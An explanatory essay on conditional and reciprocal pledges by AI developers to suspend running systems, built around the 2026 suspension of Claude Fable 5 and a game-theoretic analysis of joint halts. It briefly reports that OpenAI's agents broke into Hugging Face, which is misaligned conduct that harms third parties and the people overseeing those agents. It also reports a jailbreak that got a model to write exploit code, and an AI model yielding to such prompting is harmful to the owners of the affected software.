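# Conditional and reciprocal commitments to suspend deployed AI systems

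## What it means to suspend a running AI system only if rivals do

A conditional commitment to suspend AI is a promise by a company or a state to stop running an AI system that people already use, provided that named rivals stop running theirs. The idea comes from arms control, where one side offers to stand down if the other does. It mainly concerns the frontier developers, the few companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them) that build models at or near the highest current capability. A company that found its system too dangerous to keep running could switch it off immediately, but if its rivals ran similar systems, most of the danger would remain and its customers would move to those rivals. Making the promise conditional is a way to deal with both problems.

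A deployed system is an AI model in use, either by outside customers or inside the company that built it. To suspend it is to halt it temporarily, entirely or for stated uses, with a restart intended or at least possible. Most existing proposals for joint restraint are about pausing the training of new models or holding back their release. Some, but not all, of their reasoning applies to systems already running.

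### What can be halted

Public access is the most visible thing to suspend. It includes chat applications and the programming interfaces that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. A developer can close both in an evening, and anyone can check by sending a request.

A narrower suspension covers only agents, which are AI models that use tools to run code, change files, or send messages. A developer can remove the tools and keep the chat service running, which hurts customers who have automated their work but hardly affects the rest.

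Developers also use their own models internally. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. A developer that closed public access but let its staff keep using the model would lose revenue but keep most of its research speed, and outsiders would have difficulty detecting the internal use.

Training is a separate activity because a model in training is not yet in use, but people often include it in the same promise. It is also hard to observe, and Anthropic says training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. A promise to "pause our model" is therefore nearly useless until the developer lists the activities it covers. A halt can also be partial. For example, a developer can cap each user's requests or send certain kinds of request to a weaker model.

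Delaying a new model costs a developer future income, but its customers can keep using the old one. Suspending a running system is harsher because customers have built things on it, revenue stops within the hour, and those customers may be able to switch to a rival's product by changing a setting. How harsh it is depends on the details of the case.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations doing defensive cybersecurity, under Project Glasswing.

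Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. It required a licence to export, re-export or domestically transfer either model, with penalties for non-compliance, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how authorities can halt AI systems, cites a report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The government has not published the letter. The Record described the episode as the first known use of export controls to pull AI software, rather than chips or hardware, from public access.

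The government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals rather than shut down entirely, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. The ban also reached Anthropic's own foreign staff. As the law firm Steptoe explained to its clients, the "deemed export" rule treats giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Americans, though exempt, lost access too because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Such an exemption only works if the developer can tell who qualifies for it.

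Fable and Mythos became unavailable to all customers, while every other Anthropic model stayed available. Neither of the company's two posts describes what its American employees did with the two models internally during those weeks, which would be a serious gap in a pledge among rivals.

Anthropic and the US government still disagree about whether the danger justified the export controls. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that in its own tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. The government has made even less evidence public. A senior official told FOX Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls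 on latest AI models*, that the company's response to the jailbreak had led to the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation, and when members pressed him on who had done it, he pointed to another part of the department (S&P Global, 2026).

Users mostly improvised. Cosmic, a content platform whose customers run agents on Anthropic's models, disabled Fable and moved every agent that used it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* claims zero downtime, though the company is describing its own service. According to the same page, after Fable returned, those agents stayed on Opus 4.8 until a customer switched them back in the settings. If the fallback had been a competitor's model, the same default would have kept the customers with the competitor.

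Opus did not suit everyone as a substitute. O'Reilly described a developer who discovered, shortly before the shutdown, that Opus could not operate the tools Fable had built for him, and wrote in a note to himself that it "can't fly the ship I built." Other customers wanted refunds, and Anthropic offered prorated ones to those who had upgraded after June 9 and cancelled before June 20, according to Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch*. Based on users' posts, VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* found that some Americans were still waiting, while customers in the European Union, where the law gives buyers fourteen days to withdraw from a digital purchase, did better. Business customers have less recourse. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of export controls on frontier AI, concludes that an administrative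 order can remove a hosted model at any time, without notice and usually without any remedy in the contract.

Rivals tried to win over Fable's users during the shutdown. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reported that shares in the Chinese developer Knowledge Atlas (better known as z.ai) rose more than 30% on the following Monday, though z.ai had also just released a new model. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence. Gordon also reported that Chinese models held the top four places on the model marketplace OpenRouter, but that figure covers a week that was nearly over when Fable went down, so the shutdown can explain little of it. Palazzolo, in *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown*, heard from developers and executives who felt let down after building on Fable and were looking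 at models they could run themselves. This shows interest in alternatives but does not measure how many accounts were lost. OpenAI, the most obvious beneficiary, was also restricted. Steptoe noted that around the time Fable returned, OpenAI launched its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 organisations that the White House had approved.

A broader suspension would probably cost a developer more than the episode cost Anthropic. Anthropic could send displaced requests to Opus 4.8 and go on charging for them, but a developer that suspended all its strong models at once would have no comparable model to send them to.

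Mythos came back first, on June 26, for a selected group of over 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1, about 18 days after it went offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Subscribers could at first use only half their weekly allowance on Fable, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI timeline, records complaints about the limits and the refusals.

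Anthropic also accepted political terms. DW reported, citing a letter seen by Reuters, that the company agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. On June 12, an official had given Axios a different condition, saying the model had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps in a few weeks. The terms of return were worked out while the system was offline and Anthropic was the side losing money every day.

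### Why wait for rivals

A company that expects costs like these has a reason to ask its rivals to stop too. Let L be the income it loses during a halt, S the value of the customers it permanently loses to rivals, and D the value it places on the harm averted by halting all comparable systems. If it stops alone, it averts only a fraction f of that harm. Stopping alone is worth it when fD > L + S, while stopping together is worth it when D > L, provided no rival keeps running and takes its customers.

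Suppose a company loses L = 10 in any halt and another S = 30 if it halts alone. A joint halt has a benefit of D = 50, and a lone halt achieves a fraction f = 0.2 of that. With these invented numbers, a lone halt has a benefit of 10 and a loss of 40, while a joint halt has a benefit of 50 and a loss of 10. A company in that position can sincerely want a joint halt and still refuse to go first. If Anthropic's tests are right, f was low in the Fable case, because other available models could do what the government feared.

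In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow or pause AI development if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. It said that a lone pause "accomplishes much less" and mainly changes who is in front. The argument also applies to suspending running systems, and more strongly, because customers can leave faster than a rival can take over a research lead.

The events of June 2026 do not prove that companies will refuse to stop alone. Officials say they first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and Bove, citing Politico, mentions requests that it pull Fable voluntarily. But Anthropic's public objection was that the jailbreak was minor, and a company that thinks D is close to zero would refuse whatever its rivals did.

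The reasoning also fails when f is close to 1. If only one company's system has the dangerous flaw, switching off that system removes nearly all of the harm, and waiting for rivals is just an excuse. A joint halt eliminates S only if it covers every alternative customers might turn to. After the Fable shutdown, much of the interest went to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's consent.

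### The parts of a pledge

A complete conditional pledge states that party A will suspend system X on trigger T if parties R also suspend, as judged by J, with exemptions E, until condition C. The Fable suspension illustrates each of these elements, although it was not a pledge.

| Part | What it settles | Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Who suspends | Anthropic |
| X | Which system, and which uses of it | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers |
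| T, the trigger | The event or finding that starts the suspension | The government's concern over a reported jailbreak |
| R, the joining condition | Which rivals, or how many, must suspend too | Nobody |
| J, the trigger holder | The outside party with authority to declare that T has occurred or that C holds | The Commerce Department |
| E, the exemptions | Uses or users that may carry on | Americans on paper, nobody in practice; selected US organisations from June 26 |
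| C, the restart condition | What must be true before the system runs again | Unsettled at first, then a new classifier and three undertakings |

R is the part of a pledge that makes it conditional on what rivals do. Without R, the pledge is a unilateral promise that A will stop regardless of what the others do. Anthropic would have made such a promise if it had agreed to the officials' request.

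An if-then safety commitment has a trigger but no joining condition, so it takes effect when a specified danger arises, whatever rivals do. People also call this a "conditional pause", which causes a good deal of confusion. Anthropic made a small commitment of this kind when Fable returned. It said it would start deploying mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it had confirmed the severity, but it did not promise to suspend anything. A pledge can contain both a trigger and a joining condition, and then both must be met before anyone has to act.

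A legal order doesn't depend on a company's promise, because the state decides and the company complies or faces a penalty. An order could solve the problem of rivals by binding all of them at once, but Lutnick's letter bound only one company. At the hearing, the committee's senior Democrat complained that major policy is now made through private letters to individual firms.

An appeal for everyone to stop describes what all developers ought to do, but it does not commit any of them to doing it. Even a developer that signs the appeal makes no commitment unless it also states what it will do itself.

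Two invented promises show how easily these run together. Here is the first:

> Alder will withdraw its model from public access whenever an independent laboratory finds that the model can break into hospital networks unaided, and it urges every other developer to do the same.

The first half of this promise is an if-then commitment, and the second half is an appeal that adds no obligation for anybody, although together they sound like a collective undertaking. If the laboratory reports such a finding and a competitor, Cedar, keeps its own model running, Alder must still withdraw its model. Alder's staff may keep using the model, since the promise covers only public access.

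The second is shorter:

> Birch will switch off tool use in its agents, for customers and for its own staff, for thirty days from the date Alder and Cedar switch off theirs.

Birch's pledge is conditional because Birch owes nothing if Cedar keeps running. Its scope is better than that of Alder's promise because it covers internal use, and the thirty days serve as its restart condition. It doesn't specify what would trigger a suspension, so the three companies could be stopping for any reason or none. It also names no one to judge compliance, so Birch must decide for itself whether Cedar's internal agents have really stopped, even though it cannot see them. If Alder and Cedar had each published the same promise with the names changed, all three companies would be waiting for the other two to stop first.

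## Conditional pledges that AI companies have made or been asked to make

The promises that real companies have published are looser than Birch's. Almost none of them would switch off a product that people already use.

### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

OpenAI made the oldest of these promises in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company left the details to case-by-case agreements and gave one example of a trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

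OpenAI's pledge takes effect when a rival is about to win, whereas a pledge like Birch's takes effect when rivals stop. OpenAI would give way while the rival carried on, so its pledge does not depend on anyone else joining. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a competitor had the right values, took enough care and was close enough to success, and it would have obvious reasons to conclude that the competitor fell short on at least one of these. The pledge does not define "competing". Selling chat subscriptions is competing just as much as training models is, so a strict reader could stretch the clause to cover running products, although OpenAI never wrote that it would take any offline.

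The clause was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026. Two months earlier, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had restated its aims in *Our principles* (2026). Euronews (2026) compared that document with the Charter, found that it did not mention stepping aside, and concluded that OpenAI would no longer do it. That goes a little further than the evidence, because OpenAI had left the old text online. But a promise with no counterparty and no date can lapse without an announcement, and outsiders now have to guess which document counts.

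In a nonbinding 2023 appeal, Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

### What the hunger strikers asked of Demis Hassabis

On September 5, 2025, Michaël Trazzi, who had worked in AI for three years, mainly on safety research, began a hunger strike outside the London offices of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Another protester, Guido Reichstadter, was already fasting outside Anthropic. Trazzi's demand, addressed to Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, exists in two wordings.

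*Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) reproduces the demand from the first days of the strike, which asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would halt the development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies "agree to do so". A few days later, *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’* (Waite, 2025) quoted an open letter asking him to say that DeepMind "would agree to halt" if the other major companies "in the West and China were to do the same".

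The earlier wording is much more demanding, because DeepMind would have to halt once its rivals had agreed to, even if they had not yet done so. Under the later wording, DeepMind only has to agree to halt, and the rivals it may wait for explicitly include Chinese developers. Both versions apply only to building new models, so existing models would keep running.

Trazzi told Waite that many people thought he was demanding an immediate stop. He had picked the conditional version because he wanted something that Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to, in the next couple of weeks". Trazzi said a close colleague passed the letter on.

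Hassabis came closest to answering four months later at Davos, when the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, and repeated his old hope that laboratories would work together scientifically as AGI drew near. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter. His reply fell short of what Trazzi wanted because he said what he would advocate but made no promise about what DeepMind would do. Chang, rather than Hassabis, had also proposed the condition that the other companies be willing to pause.

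In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. Under the proposal, the frontier laboratories would coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light. Unlike Trazzi's text, this included a trigger for slowing down and a body that might judge when it had been met, but that body did not yet exist. In August Hassabis gave up the chief executive's post to work on AGI and governance, according to The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*. He became DeepMind's chair, so a personal promise from him would by then have come from someone who no longer ran the laboratory.

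### What Anthropic expects of itself

Anthropic's statement of June 2026 comes closest of these texts to a true conditional pledge, though it is weaker than its reputation suggests. The company wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems existed for checking that others had really stopped, and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

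The words "we expect" make Anthropic's statement a forecast of its own conduct, so the company would not be breaking a promise if it acted otherwise. "Slow down or temporarily pause" lets it choose the milder option. The statement is also conditional on verification systems that Anthropic says it still hopes to help build.

The joining condition depends on what "near" means. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A handful of American firms could therefore satisfy the condition among themselves if "near" means three months, but Chinese developers would also have to stop if it means a year. Anthropic probably intends the wider reading, since it says elsewhere in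 the same piece that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries.

Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It supplied none of these, but it was describing work to be done, not presenting a finished commitment.

Anthropic's pledge is to slow or pause frontier AI development, so subscribers would keep using Claude. A pledge to suspend public access could drop part of the condition attached to the development pledge, because outsiders can check for themselves whether a rival's service is still running. Anthropic could therefore make a firmer pledge about public access than it has about development, but it hasn't.

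### The summer and autumn of "pacing"

The industry began using the term "pacing" in July 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. That week, 1,134 employees of the leading companies had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and the count passed 1,200 within days.

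The signers of an open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter, according to Notebookcheck, but neither the signers nor the companies pledged to use these tools to slow down. Zvi, who supported the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also observed that it was about preparing for coordination later. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the signers may have had the regulatory climate in mind, a few weeks after the government had taken Fable offline.

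Five state legislators who sponsored the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California made a more definite request on September 3. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on every frontier laboratory to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the laboratories would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The legislators left it to the companies to decide exactly what would slow down, and by how much.

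Nine days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic committed only to the first step, and did so unilaterally (NDTV, *Governments Should Listen*, 2026). The same day, Altman wrote that independent evaluators were a great idea and that "we will do the same" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*).

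Anthropic's promise to let evaluators in is the best example so far of one laboratory's promise prompting another's. OpenAI matched it within hours, although Anthropic had not made it conditional on others joining. Letting evaluators in does not require a company to suspend any system or lose customers. Even so, the laboratories were falling short within about eleven weeks, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer who had reviewed the July letter. He judged after Amodei's next essay that they were admitting evaluators without the full access they had promised, in order to protect their intellectual property. If companies don't fully keep a commitment that demands so little of them, a commitment to give up revenue needs stronger backing than a post on X.

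Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two days later Altman likewise said "we do not mean 'stopping'", in remarks quoted in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, and added that companies need not wait for legislation to start reassuring the public. Hassabis called the direction correct but promised nothing specific. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker, which suggests that his agreement with the essay did little to slow the company.

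The governments that the last step of Amodei's plan depends on also showed no interest. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep Washington's dominance.

### The essays of November 30

Amodei and Altman both returned to the subject on the same day. Amodei's second essay lists steps Anthropic had already taken alone. The company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused general release of new frontier models until it got better at flagging misuse. It had also begun a trial rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt.

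The 14-day rule is small, but it covers more of the template than any other text here, specifying the activity, the trigger, the exemption and the date of release. It also restricts the use of a finished model inside the company, which the more ambitious statements do not. However, it only delays the start of that use and would not interrupt anything already under way. It has no joining condition, so Anthropic follows it whatever its rivals do.

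Amodei would like Congress to extend the 14 days to between 60 and 90 for every company at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he also asked for a law letting authorities follow a defined procedure to block a model's public availability, or its training and use inside the company, if it posed an unacceptable risk to society. This would shut down a running product by government order rather than through a company's pledge. Amodei's proposal differs from the letter that took Fable down mainly in having a procedure, and it would apply to all frontier companies rather than only the one that received the letter.

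*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to join a joint pause. "Infeasible" is consistent with the statement, because the systems needed to verify a pause do not exist. Whether "undesirable" is consistent depends on his reasons. Zvi found three in the essay: authoritarian states might get there first, the world would forgo AI's benefits, and Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and would stop if it no longer could. The first reason disappears if authoritarian states pause too, which is the purpose of a joining condition. The other two would remain even if every developer stopped. If they weigh heavily with Amodei, Anthropic may not want a joint pause.

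Zvi passed on a request from the blogger Scott Alexander for Amodei to say whether he would welcome an open-ended pause on the sole condition that everyone who matters joined it, or whether he thinks a pause would be bad even then. The question is worth asking of any company making a conditional promise, because the answer would separate fear of losing the race from a desire to keep racing regardless.

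Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, using a measure Pachocki had suggested a week earlier, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they also wrote that OpenAI would give up on superintelligence altogether if building it meant that people lost control of their future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. This is an if-then commitment followed by an appeal, much like Alder's. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would lie, who would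 check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

According to the same post, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether its rivals kept comparable standards. This unilateral pause fits the reasoning about lone halts, since the systems at fault were OpenAI's own agents, which had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

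The table sets these texts against the parts of a complete pledge.

| Text | What would stop | Trigger | Who else must stop | Judge | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | "Competing" with a safer project | That project nears AGI | Nobody | None named | None |
| Trazzi's demand to DeepMind, 2025 | Development of frontier models | None | All other major AI companies | None named | None |
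| Anthropic's statement, June 2026 | Frontier development, or some of its speed | None | Developers at or near the frontier | None named | None |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November 2026 | Use of a new model in capability research | End of training | Nobody | Anthropic | 14 days pass |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Progress past a capability threshold | Reaching the threshold | Meant for every laboratory, but not a condition | None named | Proof of adequate safeguards |

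### The promise that never has to be kept

The obvious complaint against conditional pledges is that companies give up very little by making them. If Hassabis had promised to halt once every major company in the West and China halted, he could have kept building models for as long as any one of them refused, and one always would, at least until governments intervened. He would have been praised for a pledge that changed nothing.

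The defence is that the promise is worth having even if it never falls due, because it reveals which companies would accept a joint halt and gives the others a reason to say the same. Whether it reveals anything depends on the odds. With L (the income lost in a halt) and D (the value of the harm averted) as before, let p be the probability that all the named rivals stop and b what a company gains in reputation by making the pledge. A company with D greater than L wants the joint halt and pledges gladly. A company with L greater than D doesn't want it, but will pledge anyway as long as

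p × (L − D) < b.

A hypothetical company with L = 10, D = 2 and b = 1 would be 8 worse off after a joint halt. If p is 1%, signing the pledge brings an expected loss of 0.08 and a gain of 1, so the company signs. If p is 50%, the expected loss is 4, so it refuses. The expected loss equals the gain at p = 1/8. Sincere and insincere companies both sign when p is lower than that, so observers can use the pledge to tell them apart only when p is higher.

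This objection is strong against a lone statement like Anthropic's in June, because the first pledge is the least likely to lead to a halt and outsiders learn the least from it. It weakens as rivals join. Each new pledge makes a joint halt more likely, so signing becomes riskier for a company that does not want one, and outsiders learn more from its signature. The calculation also assumes that a company would keep its word. A company that expects to cheat risks nothing by signing, whatever the value of p.

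Outsiders can also learn something when a company refuses to make a promise that would require almost nothing of it. The company may think a halt is more likely than it admits, or it may not want the promise quoted back to it. It may also have innocent reasons. According to Inc. Russia, Altman said on a podcast in the summer that the hard part was finding a way to slow down that would neither shut rivals out through regulation nor look like collusion between the leading laboratories.

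The value of b was probably high in the autumn of 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and one reading of Amodei's September essay that Alberto collected was that it was marketing ahead of the share sale. Anthropic's shares began trading less than two weeks before the second essay. By the inequality, a high b makes the words less informative, so what companies gave up is better evidence. Anthropic gave something up when it halted releases, as did OpenAI with its September pause, even though no rival had agreed to do the same. A conditional pledge would be more convincing from a company with that sort of record, although neither episode involved withdrawing a product from paying customers.

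Efforts to get other companies to follow have had mixed results. OpenAI matched the step on evaluators, which was specific and relatively easy to take. So far no company has matched the June statement, which was vague and would be harder to carry out. Neither Altman nor Hassabis offered a counterpart to it in their public replies to Amodei in September, and Altman ruled out "stopping" two days later.

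### Is it a way to shut out competitors?

Critics also suspect the companies' motives. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that if the rules cover only frontier laboratories with large legal budgets, those laboratories will end up writing the rules and keeping newcomers out. The Tribune raised nearly the opposite worry, that Amodei was trying to pre-empt regulation as pressure for it mounted, and that an industry-run standards body would give the companies too much influence over their own supervision. Both criticisms could apply to a company that wants to write weak rules for itself. Altman has conceded part of the charge, saying that some people in the debate may be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for concentrating control of AI in a few companies.

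Amodei's November proposals address some of these criticisms. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants existing liability for harm to continue even for companies that comply. The rules would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so a start-up with a weaker model would be exempt. OpenAI's proposal is more open to criticism because it relies on standards that the laboratories agree among themselves, and over the summer the company still preferred independent industry bodies to direct state regulation of models.

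The suspicion that leading companies want a slowdown to protect their lead has much less force against a promise to switch off running products. Leading companies that slow the training of new models go on selling the old ones, and they keep their lead if they can make everyone else slow down too. A company that suspends its product loses revenue every day, as Anthropic did in June. A joint suspension would protect the incumbents only if they could also force smaller competitors offline, so it matters which developers the pledge requires to join. If it covers only those with comparable systems, the signatories bear most of the losses, but if it covers every developer, the leaders could use their own halt to argue for closing down companies whose models were never dangerous.

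## How pledges that depend on one another take effect

If OpenAI and Google DeepMind had answered Anthropic's June 2026 statement with the same kind of pledge, each company would be waiting for the other two, like Alder, Birch and Cedar with their identical promises, and none would pause. All three would be keeping their word, but they would also be keeping it if all three had paused. The same circular dependence arises whether the pledges cover developing new models, as Anthropic's does, or running existing ones.

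Economists have found in simpler cases that promises which depend on one another can fit more than one outcome, or none. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, although each gains by cheating whatever the other does. If both players promise to match the other, they could both cooperate or both cheat and still keep their promises. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome fits both promises. The paper's other example is a pair of shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No two prices could make both advertisements true.

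### Four companies and their conditions

A group of companies is consistent if every member's joining condition holds when exactly the companies in that group have suspended their systems. The next example gives the invented companies Alder, Birch and Cedar new pledges and adds a fourth company, Dogwood. Alder will suspend its system if at least one other company does. Birch and Cedar will each suspend if at least two others do. Dogwood will never suspend.

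The group of Alder, Birch and Cedar is consistent because each has two others stopping alongside it. The empty group is also consistent, since it has no members whose conditions could fail. No other group is consistent. For example, if only Alder and Birch stopped, Birch would be one company short of its condition. The four pledges therefore allow either a halt by three companies or no halt at all.

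One can find the largest consistent group by hand. This means starting with all the companies, removing any whose condition fails, and repeating the check with those that remain until no more drop out. The table shows this process for the original pledges and for a version in which Cedar requires all three others to stop.

| Step | Still on the list, original pledges | Still on the list, Cedar needs all three others |
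|---|---|---|
| Start | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood |
| 1 | Alder, Birch, Cedar | Alder, Birch, Cedar |
| 2 | No change | Alder, Birch |
| 3 | No change | Alder |
| 4 | No change | Nobody |

Under the stricter condition, Cedar drops out because Dogwood refuses, Birch drops out because Cedar has, and Alder drops out because it is alone. Cedar may have set that condition only to be careful. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the laboratories' promises, advises a laboratory facing a burdensome step to commit to it if assured that all other frontier laboratories will take it too. If every company followed that advice exactly, one company that never joined would release all the others from their commitments.

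The smallest consistent group can be found by starting with no companies and repeatedly adding any whose condition already holds. With these pledges no company qualifies, so the group stays empty. Companies that watch each other and wait are following the same procedure, so none of them will stop unless one goes first. If Alder promised to stop unconditionally and Birch promised to stop once one other company had, Birch would follow Alder and Cedar would follow them both. But Alder made its pledge conditional so that it would not have to go first.

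The pledges must therefore specify that the largest consistent group stops. Exactly one such group exists if every condition has the form "at least this many others stop". Combining two consistent groups gives another consistent group, because each member has at least as many others stopping as before, so combining all of them gives the largest. This argument fails if a company promises to stop only while some rival keeps running, perhaps so that hospitals still have a supplier.

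The companies also need a common start time. If Alder's date is Monday and Birch's is Friday, Alder can refuse to stop on Monday because nobody else has stopped, and Birch can refuse on Friday because Alder didn't. If all the companies stop at the same hour, none has to wait for a rival to go offline first. The list of pledges must close before that hour, because a single late withdrawal can leave the other companies' conditions unmet one after another, as Cedar's stricter condition did.

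Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, proposed nearly the same rule for cutting emissions. Each country passes a law stating how much it will cut depending on what the others do, and these laws bind every country to the largest combination of cuts that satisfies all of them. In their example, country A offers to cut 1 gigatonne of carbon for every 2 gigatonnes cut worldwide, up to 10 a year. Countries B, C and D then each offer to cut 8 if the world total reaches 30. The cuts total 34, so all four offers take effect without a treaty.

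In this version, developers pledge specific amounts, which would suit those that want to throttle their systems rather than close them. A developer could promise to cut the requests it serves by a quarter if its rivals do the same, and by half if they cut theirs by half. Heitzig and colleagues assumed full compliance in their simulations, and they call their results in a fuller model of the climate and economy "mixed and somewhat inconclusive". They also concede that countries that already act unconditionally have less left to offer. Anthropic would be in that position after its unilateral delays.

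### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract is a promise to contribute to a shared project that takes effect only if enough others promise too. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that needs a dike six feet high to hold back a flood. Anything lower is useless. In his example, each resident gains 900 if everyone builds, and 950 if the others build and he does not. He gains nothing if nobody builds, and loses 100 if he builds alone.

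A laboratory may decline to pause because it fears pausing alone or because it hopes to benefit from the others' pause without pausing itself. No laboratory paused its training runs after the 2023 open letter called for it. Lawfare attributes this to the first reason, saying that none could be confident the others would follow.

The mayor can remove the fear by calling volunteers to the town hall and starting work only if enough of them turn up. That eliminates the loss of 100 but not the 950, so residents still do better by staying at home. To eliminate the 950 as well, he has to announce that the dike will be built only if every resident agrees to help. It is then stable for everyone to agree, but also for nobody to come, because a resident who expects his neighbours to stay at home has no reason to go to the hall.

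In a joint suspension, the 100 is what a company loses by going offline alone, and the 950 is what it gets by staying online and taking its rivals' customers. If the pledges take effect before every company has joined, a company that stays out can still get the 950. If they take effect only when every company has joined, any one company can block the suspension.

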